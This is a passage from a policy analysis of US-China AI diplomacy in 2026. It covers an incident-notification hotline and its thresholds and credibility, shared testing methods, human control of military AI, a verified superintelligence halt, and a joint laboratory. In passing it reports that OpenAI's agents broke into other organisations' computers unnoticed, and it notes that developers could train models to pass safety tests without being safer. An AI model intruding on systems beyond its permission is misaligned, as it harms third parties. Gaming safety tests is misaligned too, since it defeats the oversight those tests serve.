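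Almost two years passed before the next agreement. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House set out the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

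The Chinese foreign ministry described the agreement in nearly the same terms. The two accounts differed mainly over the term "super intelligence". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use it, while the ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported. On 28 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to continue the dialogue. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, he presented it as part of building a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality. That wording could make it easier for Beijing to suspend the dialogue if it thinks Washington is treating China unfairly on another issue.

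Scott Bessent described the American aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. But he warned that their interests would not always coincide.

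Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview. It did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), included a general remark by Xi about human control but no limit on military operations. That makes the 2026 understanding broader than the 2024 one but less firm.

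Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails, but he announced them on 20 November, explaining that the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked what the minimal safeguards would involve, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reported.

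The summit was separate from the next round of the official dialogue, which was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it achieved.

### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the two governments' most practical agreement, and it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

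Reporting rules have gaps in both countries. California requires incident reports, but they go to the state, not to the federal officials who would contact Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule is better suited to the victim of an attack than to a developer whose agent has attacked somebody else. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack for a week.

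Experts disagree about the threshold for notification. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give an earlier warning but might produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them. With Chan's, officials might not hear about an attack on a hospital until patients were already in danger. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

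The investor Stephen Wu wants to know "who sits at each end" of the hotline, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A diplomat can pass on an apology, but telling a hospital in Wuhan which connections to cut requires an engineer. The Cold War hotline of 1963 was a teletype machine, not the red telephone people remember, partly because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding.

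The other government also has to believe the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think one in five attacks by American AI agents is an accident. The United States sends a notice after 90 percent of accidents, but it also sends a false one after 30 percent of deliberate attacks. When a notice arrives, Chinese officials should put the chance of an accident at 43 percent. If the United States lied after only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, that chance would rise to 82 percent. Honest notices about small incidents could make the channel much more useful in a crisis by building trust.

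But the channel could also make things worse. In the second case, if no notice arrives, the chance that the attack was an accident falls from 20 percent to under 3 percent. If an American company took a week to recognise its own agents, Beijing would hear nothing for that week, and the silence would look like guilt. Officials might do better to send an early message saying they do not yet know who is responsible.

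A notice can also give away an advantage. The best proof that an attack was an accident might be the agent's own logs, but those would also reveal how the agent got in and what it could do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A government could also use the channel as a bargaining chip, refusing to answer to show its anger. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

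Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help each side understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home.

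### Trade talks and testing methods

Cooperation that went beyond incident notices would give each side more to withhold in a trade dispute. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, also chaired the first round of AI talks, and officials prepared the next round through the trade talks, according to United Daily News. The reported date of that round, 27 November, was also the day China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

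The AI talks survived one easy test. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, yet in its account of the meeting China still promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China gave up almost nothing by making that promise. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop further export controls. If so, the promise may have been part of the bargaining over chips.

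Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, would require a little more trust than sending incident notices. In November 2026, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the next talks should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then enforce its own rules without inspecting the other's laboratories. But sharing a good test for bioweapons knowledge would also reveal how to get that knowledge out of a model. A developer that knows the questions in advance could also train its model to pass without making it safer.

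These exchanges would be easy to cancel. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Either government might be tempted to cancel meetings on testing, since losing a few would do little immediate harm, though each side would keep what it had already learned.

### Agreed limits

Agreeing to a limit takes more trust because someone has to give something up. The understanding on military AI shows how hard a limit would be to enforce. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Even with a clear rule, a drone that waits for a person's approval may look like one that does not. An inspector would have to read the software to tell them apart, and could learn from it how to defeat the drone.

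Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A person who has only five seconds to approve a target may not be in control of the decision.

Limits on the size of training runs would be easier to define but probably harder to negotiate. China has long refused to join the United States and Russia as an equal partner in nuclear arms talks because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeated the argument in November, calling such talks neither fair nor realistic. Beijing could make the same argument about computing power and ask for chips before accepting a limit. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told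 the newspaper that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while the United States keeps its lead. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### A verified halt

If both countries agreed to stop work on superintelligence, each country's security would depend on catching the other cheating in time. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, but inspectors would also learn which halls hold the training chips and how the site gets its power and cooling, which would help a saboteur. They might also see how a company trains its ordinary models.

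Chips would be central to the bargaining. If the halt collapsed, the country with more chips would restart with an advantage, so China would have good reason to demand an end to export controls before it signed. But more chips would also let a Chinese project finish sooner if Beijing decided to cheat, leaving the United States less time to respond. As a compromise, the United States could sell China chips that stay in data centres open to inspectors. China would gain computing power for its economy, and the United States could see how China used it. Either side could also use the arrangement as leverage in the next trade dispute, since Washington could stop the deliveries and Beijing could send the inspectors home.

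### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want the two governments to create a single laboratory and keep it ahead of every other, which would demand still more trust. They argue that the two countries could end the race by sharing their best models, since copying a model costs almost nothing. But they prefer a joint laboratory because each country would suspect the other of keeping its best model secret.

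One proposal is to create a joint laboratory by merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. Goldstein and Salib think the laboratory could take more care over safety without a rival to beat.

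The proposal welcomes leaks, on the grounds that in a joint laboratory "leaks are a feature". But Washington would find the equal division of computing power very hard to accept. On The Korea Times' rough figures, it would cut the American share of the world's AI computing power from 75 percent to 45 percent. The United States would have to hand over much of its extra computing power, or help China build enough to catch up, which is the opposite of its current policy.

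The two countries already share one large scientific project, ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France whose members also include Russia. It grew out of the 1985 Geneva summit, where Mikhail Gorbachev suggested to Ronald Reagan that their countries work together on nuclear fusion. The project has survived many political quarrels, but its builders do not expect full research to begin until the 2030s. Its members can tolerate such delays because none of them expects the reactor to help win a war.

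A government that expected AI to be decisive would have more reason to betray its partner. It could take a copy of the joint laboratory's latest model, bring its researchers home and continue alone, or threaten to do so whenever it wanted a concession on tariffs or Taiwan. It could also run a secret project that used everything the laboratory discovered. To keep such a project from overtaking the laboratory, each country would still have to inspect the other's data centres.
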